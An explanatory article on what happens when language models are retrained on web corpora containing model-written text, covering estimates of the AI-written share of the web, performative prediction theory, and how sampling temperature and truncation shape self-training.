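# Retraining language models on corpora that contain their own and other models' outputs

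## How model-written text enters training data

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train language models on large collections of writing, much of it from the public web. People then use the models to write product descriptions, blog posts, news stories and whole websites. Some of that output is published on the web, where developers collect it as training data for the next model.

Researchers have worried about this loop mainly because of model collapse, the loss of rare text when successive models train on earlier models' outputs. A less familiar worry is that language models, like some forecasts, can help bring about what they predict. A rumour that a bank will fail, for example, can help cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Language models produce text as well as predict it, so the models that write a good part of the web help make the text on which developers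 score later models.

### Prediction, log loss and entropy

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. This lowers the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text. For a token x after a context c, a model with parameters θ has a log loss of −log p_θ(x | c). The loss is zero when the model gave the token a probability of 1 and large when that probability was close to zero.

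Suppose that when people write "The museum opens at", the next word is "nine" half the time, "ten" a quarter of the time, and "noon" and "dusk" an eighth of the time each. The first two columns below show these shares and the loss on each word, in bits (base-2 logarithms), for a model that has learned the shares exactly. The other two columns cover sampling, which comes next.

| Next word | Share in human text | Log loss (bits) | Share at temperature 0.5 | Share with only the top two words |
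|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 50% | 1 | 73% | 67% |
| ten | 25% | 2 | 18% | 33% |
| noon | 12.5% | 3 | 4.5% | 0% |
| dusk | 12.5% | 3 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Entropy | 1.75 bits | | 1.19 bits | 0.92 bits |

This model's average loss is 1.75 bits per word. This is the entropy of the human distribution, the uncertainty in the text itself, and no predictor can average less. A worse model that gives each of the four words a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits on every word, and the extra 0.25 bits measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. Average log loss, also called cross-entropy, is always the sum of these two parts, so it can fall because the model improved or because the text became easier to predict. In ordinary training the text stays fixed, so the loss can fall only if the model improves, but over several rounds of the loop the text changes as well.

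### Sampling

To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. With plain sampling, the exact model would produce "dusk" in the museum sentence an eighth of the time, and its output would be as hard to predict as human writing.

Many systems adjust the model's probabilities before sampling a token. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Values of T below 1 make likely tokens more likely, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. At T = 0.5, the chance of "nine" rises from 50% to 73%. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2 or p = 0.75, "noon" and "dusk" can't be sampled. Both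 adjustments are reasonable because a model's estimates for rare tokens are often poor, and one bad token can spoil a paragraph.

Lowering the sampling temperature or truncating the distribution makes the output easier to predict. The exact model has an average loss of 1.75 bits on human text, but only 1.36 bits on its own samples at T = 0.5 and 1.33 bits on its truncated samples, even though it is no better at predicting human text than before. A second model that fitted the T = 0.5 samples perfectly would have a loss of 1.19 bits on them.

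Later training, as well as sampling settings, can make a model's output differ from the text it learned from. Anthropic describes a stage in which the model generates several responses to a prompt, human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and the feedback gradually changes what the model produces.

### The loop, step by step

A developer trains and deploys a model. People post some of its output on the web, often after choosing between drafts or editing them. Crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save their contents, pick up the posted text. The developer filters what they collect and trains the next model on what remains. One round of this loop is called a generation.

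Some developers run their own crawlers, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which collects pages that anyone can open freely. Many also rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose public archive goes back to 2008 and gains a new snapshot about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.74 billion page captures per snapshot since 2019, of which 58% held at least 500 characters of usable text.

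Filtering discards most crawled text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that FineWeb, a public training corpus, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and that a classifier for educational quality kept only 1.3 trillion of them for a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses the German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from FineWeb-2, a related corpus that was deduplicated and filtered for quality separately for each language.

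A crawled page may never reach a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested this with pages from tools that some website owners use to trap AI crawlers in mazes of nonsense. The nonsense here came from a Markov chain, a simple generator that picks each word based on the few before it. Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in two of its snapshots. The researchers found one of them among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those snapshots, and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. When they rebuilt the filtering process, 3% of the archived maze pages survived it. These pages were gibberish, and a filter that looks for signs of junk is much less likely to reject the fluent prose that language models write.

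When training starts again, a new model can inherit from an old one through the old model's parameters or through training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior one, where a fine-tune is an existing model trained further. Such a model doesn't start from its predecessors' parameters, so anything it inherits from them comes through training data.

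### Accident and design

Synthetic text, which is text written by a language model, enters a corpus in two ways. The first is accidental contamination, in which a developer collects web pages for their human writing and also gets some model output, in an amount nobody chose. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting such contamination, argues that developers must now assume any large crawl contains an unknown amount of it.

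Developers also make synthetic text on purpose. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) generated a 32-billion-token corpus of textbooks for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examines a method in which a model rewrites existing web pages into structured formats such as tutorials. One configuration, using Meta's Llama 3.2, produced more than ten million documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures in response to a California law on training data, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* includes synthetic data among the company's sources.

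A developer who generates training text knows which model wrote it and how much there is, and can inspect it before use. For the textbook corpus, developers compared every generated book with the tests they planned to use and removed 579 that overlapped. With text from a crawl, a developer first has to work out which pages a model wrote.

Both routes increase the synthetic share λ, the fraction of a training corpus that is synthetic text. If P* is the distribution of human text, the corpus is a mixture of (1 − λ) parts P* and λ parts model output. Much of the theory of retraining depends on λ, so it would help to know how much of the web is model-written.

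### How much of the web is synthetic

The best-known estimate comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page with Open Pangram, a detector that rates text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted pages at 0.2 or above as showing signs of AI authorship. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed such signs. Among pages in that sample with a publication date after November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, the figure was 35%.

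The two numbers differ mostly because a snapshot of the web includes many old pages. A recipe from 2012 that is still online counts towards the 10%, even though no chatbot could have written it. The 35% leaves such pages out, but it is based on fewer pages. According to the methodology notes for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, or at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 in any one sample, and these are not a random subset of the web. The 35% may therefore not hold for new pages without a date. If it did, new pages could make up only a bit over a quarter of the whole July sample. If they make up more than that, AI text must be rarer among the undated ones.

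Signs of AI authorship also vary widely by type of site. In the 2026 samples, Bestvater and colleagues found them on 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .edu and .gov figures are probably too high, because Open Pangram flagged about half a percent of .edu pages and a third of a percent of .gov pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have written any of them. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from the same period.

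Pew Research Center checked its detector by running 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial model. The two detectors gave the same result on 96% of pages, but detectors that label nearly everything human will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61 out of a possible 1. Pew's percentages are also the raw share of pages flagged, uncorrected for AI text that the detector missed.

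Visokay and colleagues did correct for both kinds of error. They scored 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, using crawls from before 2022 to estimate false alarms and texts of known authorship to estimate misses. Their estimate for August 2026 was about 24% of pages in all languages and 32.8% of English pages, more than three times Pew's English figure from a month earlier. Missed pages can't explain most of that gap. Open Pangram detected 72% of fully AI-generated English text on one benchmark, and adjusting Pew's 10% for that rate and for 1% of false alarms raises it only to about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, and they seem to have set the same detector to flag more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of their English pages from before 2022. For now, the evidence supports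 only a rough estimate of between a tenth and a third of English pages.

The change is sharper among new sites. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took at most one page per host, in its earliest archived version, and ran its longest English paragraph through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. Pew's 35% is not directly comparable, because it averages over everything published between late 2022 and July 2026. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) applied a stricter test, counting a site only when the overwhelming majority of its pages looked machine-written, and still found a rise from 2% of new sites in the second half of 2022 to 25% in the first half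 of 2025.

λ differs from these percentages for several reasons. Training corpora pool many years of crawls, most of them from before ChatGPT, which lowers λ relative to the latest snapshot. Quality filters may lower it further if they favour well-known sites, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most heavily linked group of domains and on 27.5% in the least linked. But developers count tokens rather than pages, which raises λ because long pages were about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text (30.2% against 15.2%). Text that developers generate on purpose raises it further.

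Evidence on whether the new text is more uniform is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning between pages was 33% higher among AI-written or AI-assisted sites than among the rest. But the share of AI text in a month's sample had no detectable relation to how well the pages compressed with gzip, a standard program that shortens files by exploiting repeated strings. Gzip is a cruder predictor than a language model and could easily miss regularities that a model would exploit, so the gzip result doesn't settle how much easier the web has become to predict.

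The museum sentence shows why it would matter. If a model has a loss of 1.75 bits on human text and 1.36 bits on its own cautious samples, its score will improve as more of those samples enter the corpus, even if it learns nothing more about how people write. If a model's text is then used to test its successor, does training favour models that make text easy to predict?

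## Retraining as repeated risk minimization

Machine-learning theory usually treats the data as given, so it doesn't account for a model that changes the text on which developers will score its successor. Economists faced a similar problem with forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts were bound to be wrong, because people would act on them and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the reply, that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be right, to work from 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and by Herbert Simon. For example, a published poll might sway some voters. If small changes in a candidate's predicted vote share cause only small changes in the actual share, then a plot of actual share against predicted share is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge.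 The curve must cross the diagonal, where the two shares are equal, and a pollster who publishes the share at that crossing will be right even though the poll affected the vote.

A prediction can also change what people do in a way that makes it wrong, and the same mathematics covers this case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast a video that people watch because a platform predicted they would like it with a road that fills up because a navigation service predicted light traffic.

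### The distribution map and the retraining loop

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to machine learning. They describe a model's influence with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of future data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. In one of their examples, a bank charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the bank's future loan records depend on its model.

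A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data. A model can therefore have a low performative risk because it predicts well or because it brings about data that are easy to predict.

Developers seldom know the distribution map. What they usually do is retrain: they collect the data that arrived under the current model and fit a new one. Perdomo and colleagues' name for the idealized version is repeated risk minimization:

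θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here the data come from the old model, θₜ, and stay fixed during the search for the new one. A candidate model's score therefore doesn't reflect the data that would result from deploying it.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. In ordinary machine learning, the best model on the fixed data has both properties, but when a model influences its data, a stable model may not be optimal.

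### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The forecast chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is how much X shifts the true chance apart from the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast influences it.

When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a coin with X = +1 and a forecast of 50% lands heads 70% of the time. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance of heads by a fifth of a point.

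Suppose the forecaster starts at θ = 0. The tosses come up heads 70% of the time, so retraining gives θ = 0.2, a forecast of 70%. Deploying that forecast raises the true chance to 74%, and the next round gives θ = 0.24. That raises the true chance to 74.8%, and the round after gives θ = 0.248. Each new θ is 0.2 plus a fifth of the old one, so the sequence tends to 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time, so retraining changes nothing.

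The optimum is at a different point. Perdomo and colleagues score forecasts by squared loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Like log loss, it splits into the uncertainty of the outcome and a penalty for a wrong forecast.

| θ | Forecast | True chance | Loss from the coin's randomness | Loss from the wrong forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
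| 0 (start) | 50% | 70% | 0.2100 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecaster overstates the coin's bias. Announcing 83.3% (θ = 0.333) makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast's error raises it. Retraining moves the forecaster away from this optimum. The best fit to the data that θ = 0.333 produces is 0.267, and further rounds lead back to 0.25. Retraining with log loss would take the same steps, because log loss is also lowest when the forecast equals the true chance. The optimum under log loss would be about 0.31, which also overstates the bias.

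Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into learning (a better fit to the current data) and steering (a shift to data with a lower loss). Moving from the stable coin forecast to the optimal one raises the loss on the current data by 0.0069, but the shift in the data lowers it by 0.0111, for a net improvement of 0.0042. Each round of repeated risk minimization involves only learning. The data shift after every deployment, but that shift plays no part in choosing the model. Anyone who argues that log loss rewards predictable text therefore has to show how steering enters training.

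### When retraining settles down

The coin converges quickly because the forecast has little influence on it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters: on any data point, it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ. A fixed dataset then has exactly one best model.
- The loss is smooth: its gradient, the list of its slopes in each parameter, changes by at most β times any change in the data point or in the parameters.
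- The distribution map has limited sensitivity: a change of size r in the parameters moves the data by at most L × r. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most ρ.

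The proof compares two deployed models over one round of retraining. If their parameters differ by r, their data differ by at most Lr, so the gradients computed on those data differ by at most βLr. Because the loss curves upwards with strength γ, the two best-fitting models then differ by at most βLr/γ, which is ρr. Retraining therefore brings any two starting points closer together. In the coin example the factor is 0.2, so the distance from the stable point shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and then 0.002.

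Convergence can fail if any of the conditions is missing. To show this for strong convexity, Perdomo and colleagues use a loss that is linear in θ, with θ confined between −1 and 1. Retraining puts θ at the end of the range where the loss is lowest, and the resulting data move the minimum to the opposite end. Retraining therefore jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model influences the data, even though θ = 0 is stable. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and no stable forecast exists.

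Abrupt responses of this kind are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff.

When influence is strong enough to push ρ above 1, stable models can still exist, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. A developer can lower ρ by adding a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ, but Anagnostides and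 colleagues warn that a heavy penalty may remove the stable models worth finding.

These are worst cases, and retraining often does better. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants changed details, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their details a little, but failed to settle when they changed them a lot. A variant that took one small training step per round also settled when the changes were small, although none of its settings met the theorem's condition on sensitivity.

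One way to avoid these conditions is to choose at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo showed that, for many standard training methods, a random draw from all the models produced so far becomes stable on average, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data they jointly brought about. This holds for any distribution map, including abrupt ones. Their follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of deployments needed to roughly the number of parameters times a factor that grows slowly with the precision required. That is a great improvement for small models but offers little to a developer whose model has billions of parameters. The method also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

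### How good a stable model is

Stability is easier to check than optimality. To test for stability, a developer collects data under the current model, retrains, and sees whether the new model does better on those data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to establish optimality, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would bring about, and those data don't exist until someone deploys that model. Searching step by step for lower performative risk isn't reliable either. Perdomo and colleagues found cases in which the performative risk curves downwards, so that the lowest point lies at an edge of the range, even though all the conditions for convergence hold.

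They also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak. If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most K times any change in the data, a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2KL/γ apart, a bound that loosens as the sensitivity L grows. Without such conditions, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, as in earlier constructions that Farina and Perdomo cite, so the convergence of retraining is no evidence that the resulting model is good.

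### The language-model case

Language models don't meet the conditions of the original theorem. Farina and Perdomo note that even in logistic regression, a far simpler model, log loss isn't strongly convex unless the developer adds a penalty. Yet the retraining loop for language models is easier to analyse than most, because the text a model writes follows the model's own distribution.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works with the probabilities a model assigns instead of its parameters. Let Pₜ be the model of generation t, seen as a set of next-token distributions, one for each context. Let Qₜ be the distribution of the text on which the developer trains the next model. In every context, average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the text's. Given unlimited text and a model flexible enough to fit it exactly, training therefore yields

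Pₜ₊₁ = Qₜ.

The next model is the data distribution. If the synthetic share λ of the corpus all comes from the current model, and P* is again the distribution of human text, then Qₜ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ, and subtracting P* from both sides gives

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*).

For every token in every context, the model's difference from human text is multiplied by λ in each generation. At λ = 0.9, where the previous model wrote nine tokens in ten, 35% of the original difference remains after 10 generations and 0.5% after 50. At λ = 1/3, 0.4% remains after 5 generations.

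In the museum sentence, suppose the first model gives "nine" a probability of 70%, instead of the human 50%, and reduces the probabilities of the other three words in proportion. At λ = 0.9, the next model gives "nine" 68%, the one after that 66.2%, and the tenth retrained model 57%. Loss on human text, measured above its entropy, falls from 0.126 to 0.014 bits per word, even though most of the training text comes from models.

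Human text is therefore the only stable point for any λ below 1. Here λ takes the place of ρ in the general theorem, and it is below 1 whenever the corpus contains any human text. Strong influence slows convergence but can't prevent it.

The loop returns exactly to human text, whereas the coin settled at 0.25, beyond its natural lean of 0.2. In both cases, the next model is a fixed part plus a multiple of the current one. For the coin, the forecast's influence is added to the full natural lean. In a corpus, each model-written token replaces a human one, so as the model's weight rises to λ, the human weight falls to 1 − λ. At the stable point, this reduction in human weight cancels the model's added influence.

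All this depends on strong idealizations. In a finite corpus, some rare phrases will be missing by chance, and the next model can't learn them. Real training also leaves errors, so the fit isn't exact. If every training run added the same small error e, the model's distance from human text would grow toward e/(1 − λ), which is ten times e at λ = 0.9. Hardt's argument also treats P* as fixed, though people who read a lot of model text may come to write differently. And it assumes that plain samples of the model's output enter the corpus, although lower temperatures, truncation and human selection often alter what gets included.

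The idealizations matter most when applying the result to model collapse. If the first model had learned human text perfectly, the equation would keep every later model perfect too, at any λ. Hardt's result shows that mixing in model output doesn't by itself drive a series of models away from human text, but it can't rule out collapse because it leaves out the sampling error that causes rare text to disappear.

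### Why the parameters don't have to behave

A neural network's loss is far from convex in its parameters. Swapping two of its internal units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. A network therefore has many equally good settings, whereas a strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum. This seems to rule out applying the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, who track how far the parameters move from one round to the next.

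But readers respond to a model's text, not its parameters, so two networks that make identical predictions will have identical effects. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore rebuilds the theory with a distribution map that depends on predictions. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions, which is true of most common losses. In exchange, the paper makes a stronger assumption about the data, which is that deploying a different model can change how often cases occur but can't create previously impossible cases or eliminate existing ones. Under these conditions, retraining converges to a stable set of predictions, or close to one if averaging two networks' predictions can give a result that none of the possible networks produces.

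Their theorem doesn't quite cover language models, because it requires a limit on how steep the loss can get, and log loss becomes arbitrarily steep as a probability approaches zero. Hardt doesn't need that limit. The best prediction in each context is the distribution of the text there, so Hardt can use that distribution directly instead of analyzing the search through the parameters. The mix of contexts can change from one generation to the next, as long as every relevant context still appears.

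Hardt assumes that training finds the best fit. Convexity normally guarantees that a developer can find it.

### When human text grows scarce

So far λ has stayed constant, but the share of fresh human text, 1 − λ, may well fall as models write more. Hardt found that the models still converge to human text if the sum of this share over all generations grows without limit. If the sum stays finite, and no generation trains on human text alone, some of the first model's difference from human text remains forever.

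Even if the share of human text shrinks toward zero, the departure can still vanish, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. If the human share in successive generations is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, the shares add up to infinity, and the departure remaining after t generations is 1/(t + 1) of the original, which tends to zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, they add up to only about 0.64, and half of the original departure never goes away.

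In practice, developers pool text from many years. The basic framework can't represent this because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, its distribution map has no memory, so the data distribution after each deployment is the same as if that model were the first ever deployed.

Hardt therefore considers separately the case where a developer keeps all earlier text in the training pool and adds new text in each generation. After exact training, the current model's distribution matches the pool's, so adding more of the model's output leaves the pool's distribution unchanged. Only new human text changes it, and the size of the change depends on that text's share of the pool, so the same amount of new human text has less effect as the pool grows.

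If a developer adds constant amounts of human and synthetic text, the remaining departure shrinks roughly as t^(−h), where h is the human share of each addition. The table compares this with training on the latest mixture alone, assuming the first pool was as large as each later addition.

| Human share of new text | Old text discarded: left after 10 generations | after 50 | Old text kept: left after 10 generations | after 50 |
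|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 81% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.1% | practically none | 34% | 16% |

With a human share of 10%, halving the remaining departure takes about a thousand times as many generations as have already passed, because keeping old text also keeps its mistakes. This slow change is harmless if the original pool was human writing, because then there is no departure to undo and the pool stays where it is. Most web text from before ChatGPT is human writing.

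The models still converge eventually if each generation adds a constant amount of new human text, unless the pool grows too fast. For example, if the pool doubles every generation while the amount of new human text stays at a tenth of the original pool, about 90% of the first model's departure from human text becomes permanent.

When the corpus contains no human text (λ = 1), the equation reduces to Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ, so every model is stable. A model that gives "nine" a probability of 50% will reproduce itself exactly, and so will one that gives it 70% or 100%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs, and here the comparison is almost literal. The model that always writes "nine" has a loss of zero on its own text, while the one that copies human habits has a loss of 1.75 bits on its own. Retraining doesn't turn the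 second into the first, because each already fits its own text as well as any model could.

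## What a model learns from its own samples

When a corpus contains no human text, exact retraining leaves every model unchanged. That result describes fully trained models fitted to unlimited text, but real training processes a few samples at a time. This process might seem to make a model more and more certain. A model that gives "nine" a probability of 70% writes "nine" more often than any other word, and every "nine" in its training text raises that probability.

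When a model trains on its own samples, common words appear more often than rare ones, but each rare word changes the model more, and on average the two effects cancel exactly.

### Why the average step is zero

A training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the log loss. The slope of a logarithm is one over the number inside it, so the gradient for a sampled token x is −∇p_θ(x)/p_θ(x), where ∇ stands for the slopes in all the parameters. To get the average gradient, weight each token by the chance of drawing it and add up:

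Σ p_θ(x) × [−∇p_θ(x) / p_θ(x)] = −Σ ∇p_θ(x) = −∇[Σ p_θ(x)] = −∇1 = 0.

When the slope of the log-probability is averaged over a model's own samples, each token's chance of being drawn cancels the same probability in the denominator. This leaves the slope of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

Suppose a model of a coin has one parameter, p, the probability of heads, and p = 0.7. When the model trains on its own samples, each heads raises p by 1/0.7 = 1.43 times the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and each tails lowers p by 1/0.3 = 3.33 times the learning rate. Heads comes up 70% of the time, so the average increase (0.7 × 1.43 = 1) equals the average decrease (0.3 × 3.33 = 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, heads moves p to 0.714 and tails moves it to 0.667, and the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.7.

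The same cancellation holds for a network with billions of parameters, and for whole documents as well as single tokens. It requires treating the sampled text as fixed data, as repeated risk minimization does, but it doesn't require a convex loss or a network flexible enough to fit any text.

The point of zero slope is the minimum of the log loss. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows this by splitting log loss into entropy and a penalty. On an old model's samples, the penalty is zero only for an exact copy of that model. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) works through a language with two tokens, in which the model predicts each token from the one before, using one probability for each possible preceding token. With unlimited text, retraining reproduces any values of these two probabilities, whether the text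 is close to random or repeats one token for long stretches.

### Noise without direction

The coin's expected gradient is zero, but no single flip gives a gradient of zero. The variance of the gradient is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), or 4.76 at p = 0.7. This variance is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to its parameters. In a network it is a matrix, F, with an entry for every pair of parameters. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model trains on m independent samples from its own distribution, the average gradient has mean zero and covariance F/m. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore halves the typical size of the noise.

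If the model draws new samples after every step, its parameters form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is always its current value, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Huang and colleagues prove this for plain gradient steps. The model's probabilities follow the same rule only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the square of the learning rate. With one flip per step and a learning rate of 0.01, the coin's p typically moves about 0.022 per step, and after 25 steps it is typically about 0.11 from where it started, in either direction. With 100 flips per step, it is about 0.011 away. Over many rounds, these random movements can reduce the variety of the model's outputs.

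The noise arises because log loss on a sample depends only on which token was sampled. Huang and colleagues contrast this with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and training compares its probabilities with a teacher's. If the student and teacher are identical, the difference is zero for every sample, so training doesn't update the student.

Sampling noise that is harmless at a low learning rate can damage a model at a high one. *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) describes training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on its own sequences one after another. The model collapsed into repeating the same tokens, and it collapsed faster at higher learning rates. Its loss on its own text fell almost to zero, while its loss on held-out text rose. The effect of the learning rate fits the explanation that sampling noise caused the collapse, although any sharpening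 during sampling would also have pushed the model toward repetition.

### Temperature and truncation

The average step is no longer zero if the software changes the model's probabilities before sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, a coin with p = 0.7 comes up heads 77% of the time. The average step then raises p by the learning rate times (0.77/0.7 − 0.23/0.3), or about 0.33 times the learning rate. Training keeps raising p until it reaches 0.77. If the developer then samples the retrained model at 0.7, heads comes up 85% of the time.

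| Generation | Chance of heads | Odds of heads | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent temperature for the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| After 1 round | 0.77 | 3.4 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.85 | 5.6 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.92 | 11.8 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The last column follows from the rule that temperatures multiply, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) prove in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. Three rounds at 0.7, each with an exact fit, have the same effect as sampling the first model once at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. After ten rounds the equivalent temperature is below 0.03 and heads is practically certain. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect, and one round at 1.43 would undo a round at 0.7.

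Truncation acts faster. If top-p sampling with p = 0.7 leaves only heads, the training text contains no tails, and a model that fits it exactly gives heads a probability of 1. A real network can't give tails a probability of exactly zero, so further training keeps lowering that probability.

In all these cases, log loss still fits the model to the samples, but the samples no longer match the model's distribution.

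### Why the likeliest answer amplifies bias

Lowering the temperature towards zero amounts to always choosing the most likely output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A tagging model that always picks the more likely label tags them all as nurses. If users post those tags and a developer collects them, the new training data will contain fewer women labelled as doctors than before.

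A model that samples its labels calls two-thirds of the women nurses and one-third doctors, so the share stays the same. But it is right only 56% of the time, while a model that always answers "nurse" is right 67% of the time. A developer who judges the models by accuracy alone will therefore prefer the one that always answers "nurse", which makes the next dataset more biased.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of a model's outputs differs from the bias of its training data by at most a small amount δ. They prove that if each round adds m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones, the model's bias stays within δ × (m + k)/m of the human bias after any number of rounds. With one model label for every human label, the limit is 2δ, and with nine it is 10δ. If λ is the model-labelled share of the new data, the factor (m + k)/m equals 1/(1 −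 λ), which also limits how far a repeated fitting error can build up in Hardt's equation. The proof assumes that only the labels change between rounds, not the kind of photographs.

In their experiments with text, they had language models complete prompts that tend to draw out offensive language, then trained on the completions. Both toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds. As expected, sampling was far more stable than beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence. Surprisingly, overfitting made beam search more stable. Earlier work had found that a classifier that has memorized its training set reproduces that set's mix of labels, even when it always gives its top answer, and the overfitted language model seems to have behaved similarly.

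### How self-distillation improved a coding model

Changing the samples can also help a model. In the Apple experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. They did not run the programs and removed only empty or one-line answers. They then fine-tuned the model on its own solutions with ordinary log loss. The share of the 131 programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6 that it solved on a single try rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The method also improved five other models by 2.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

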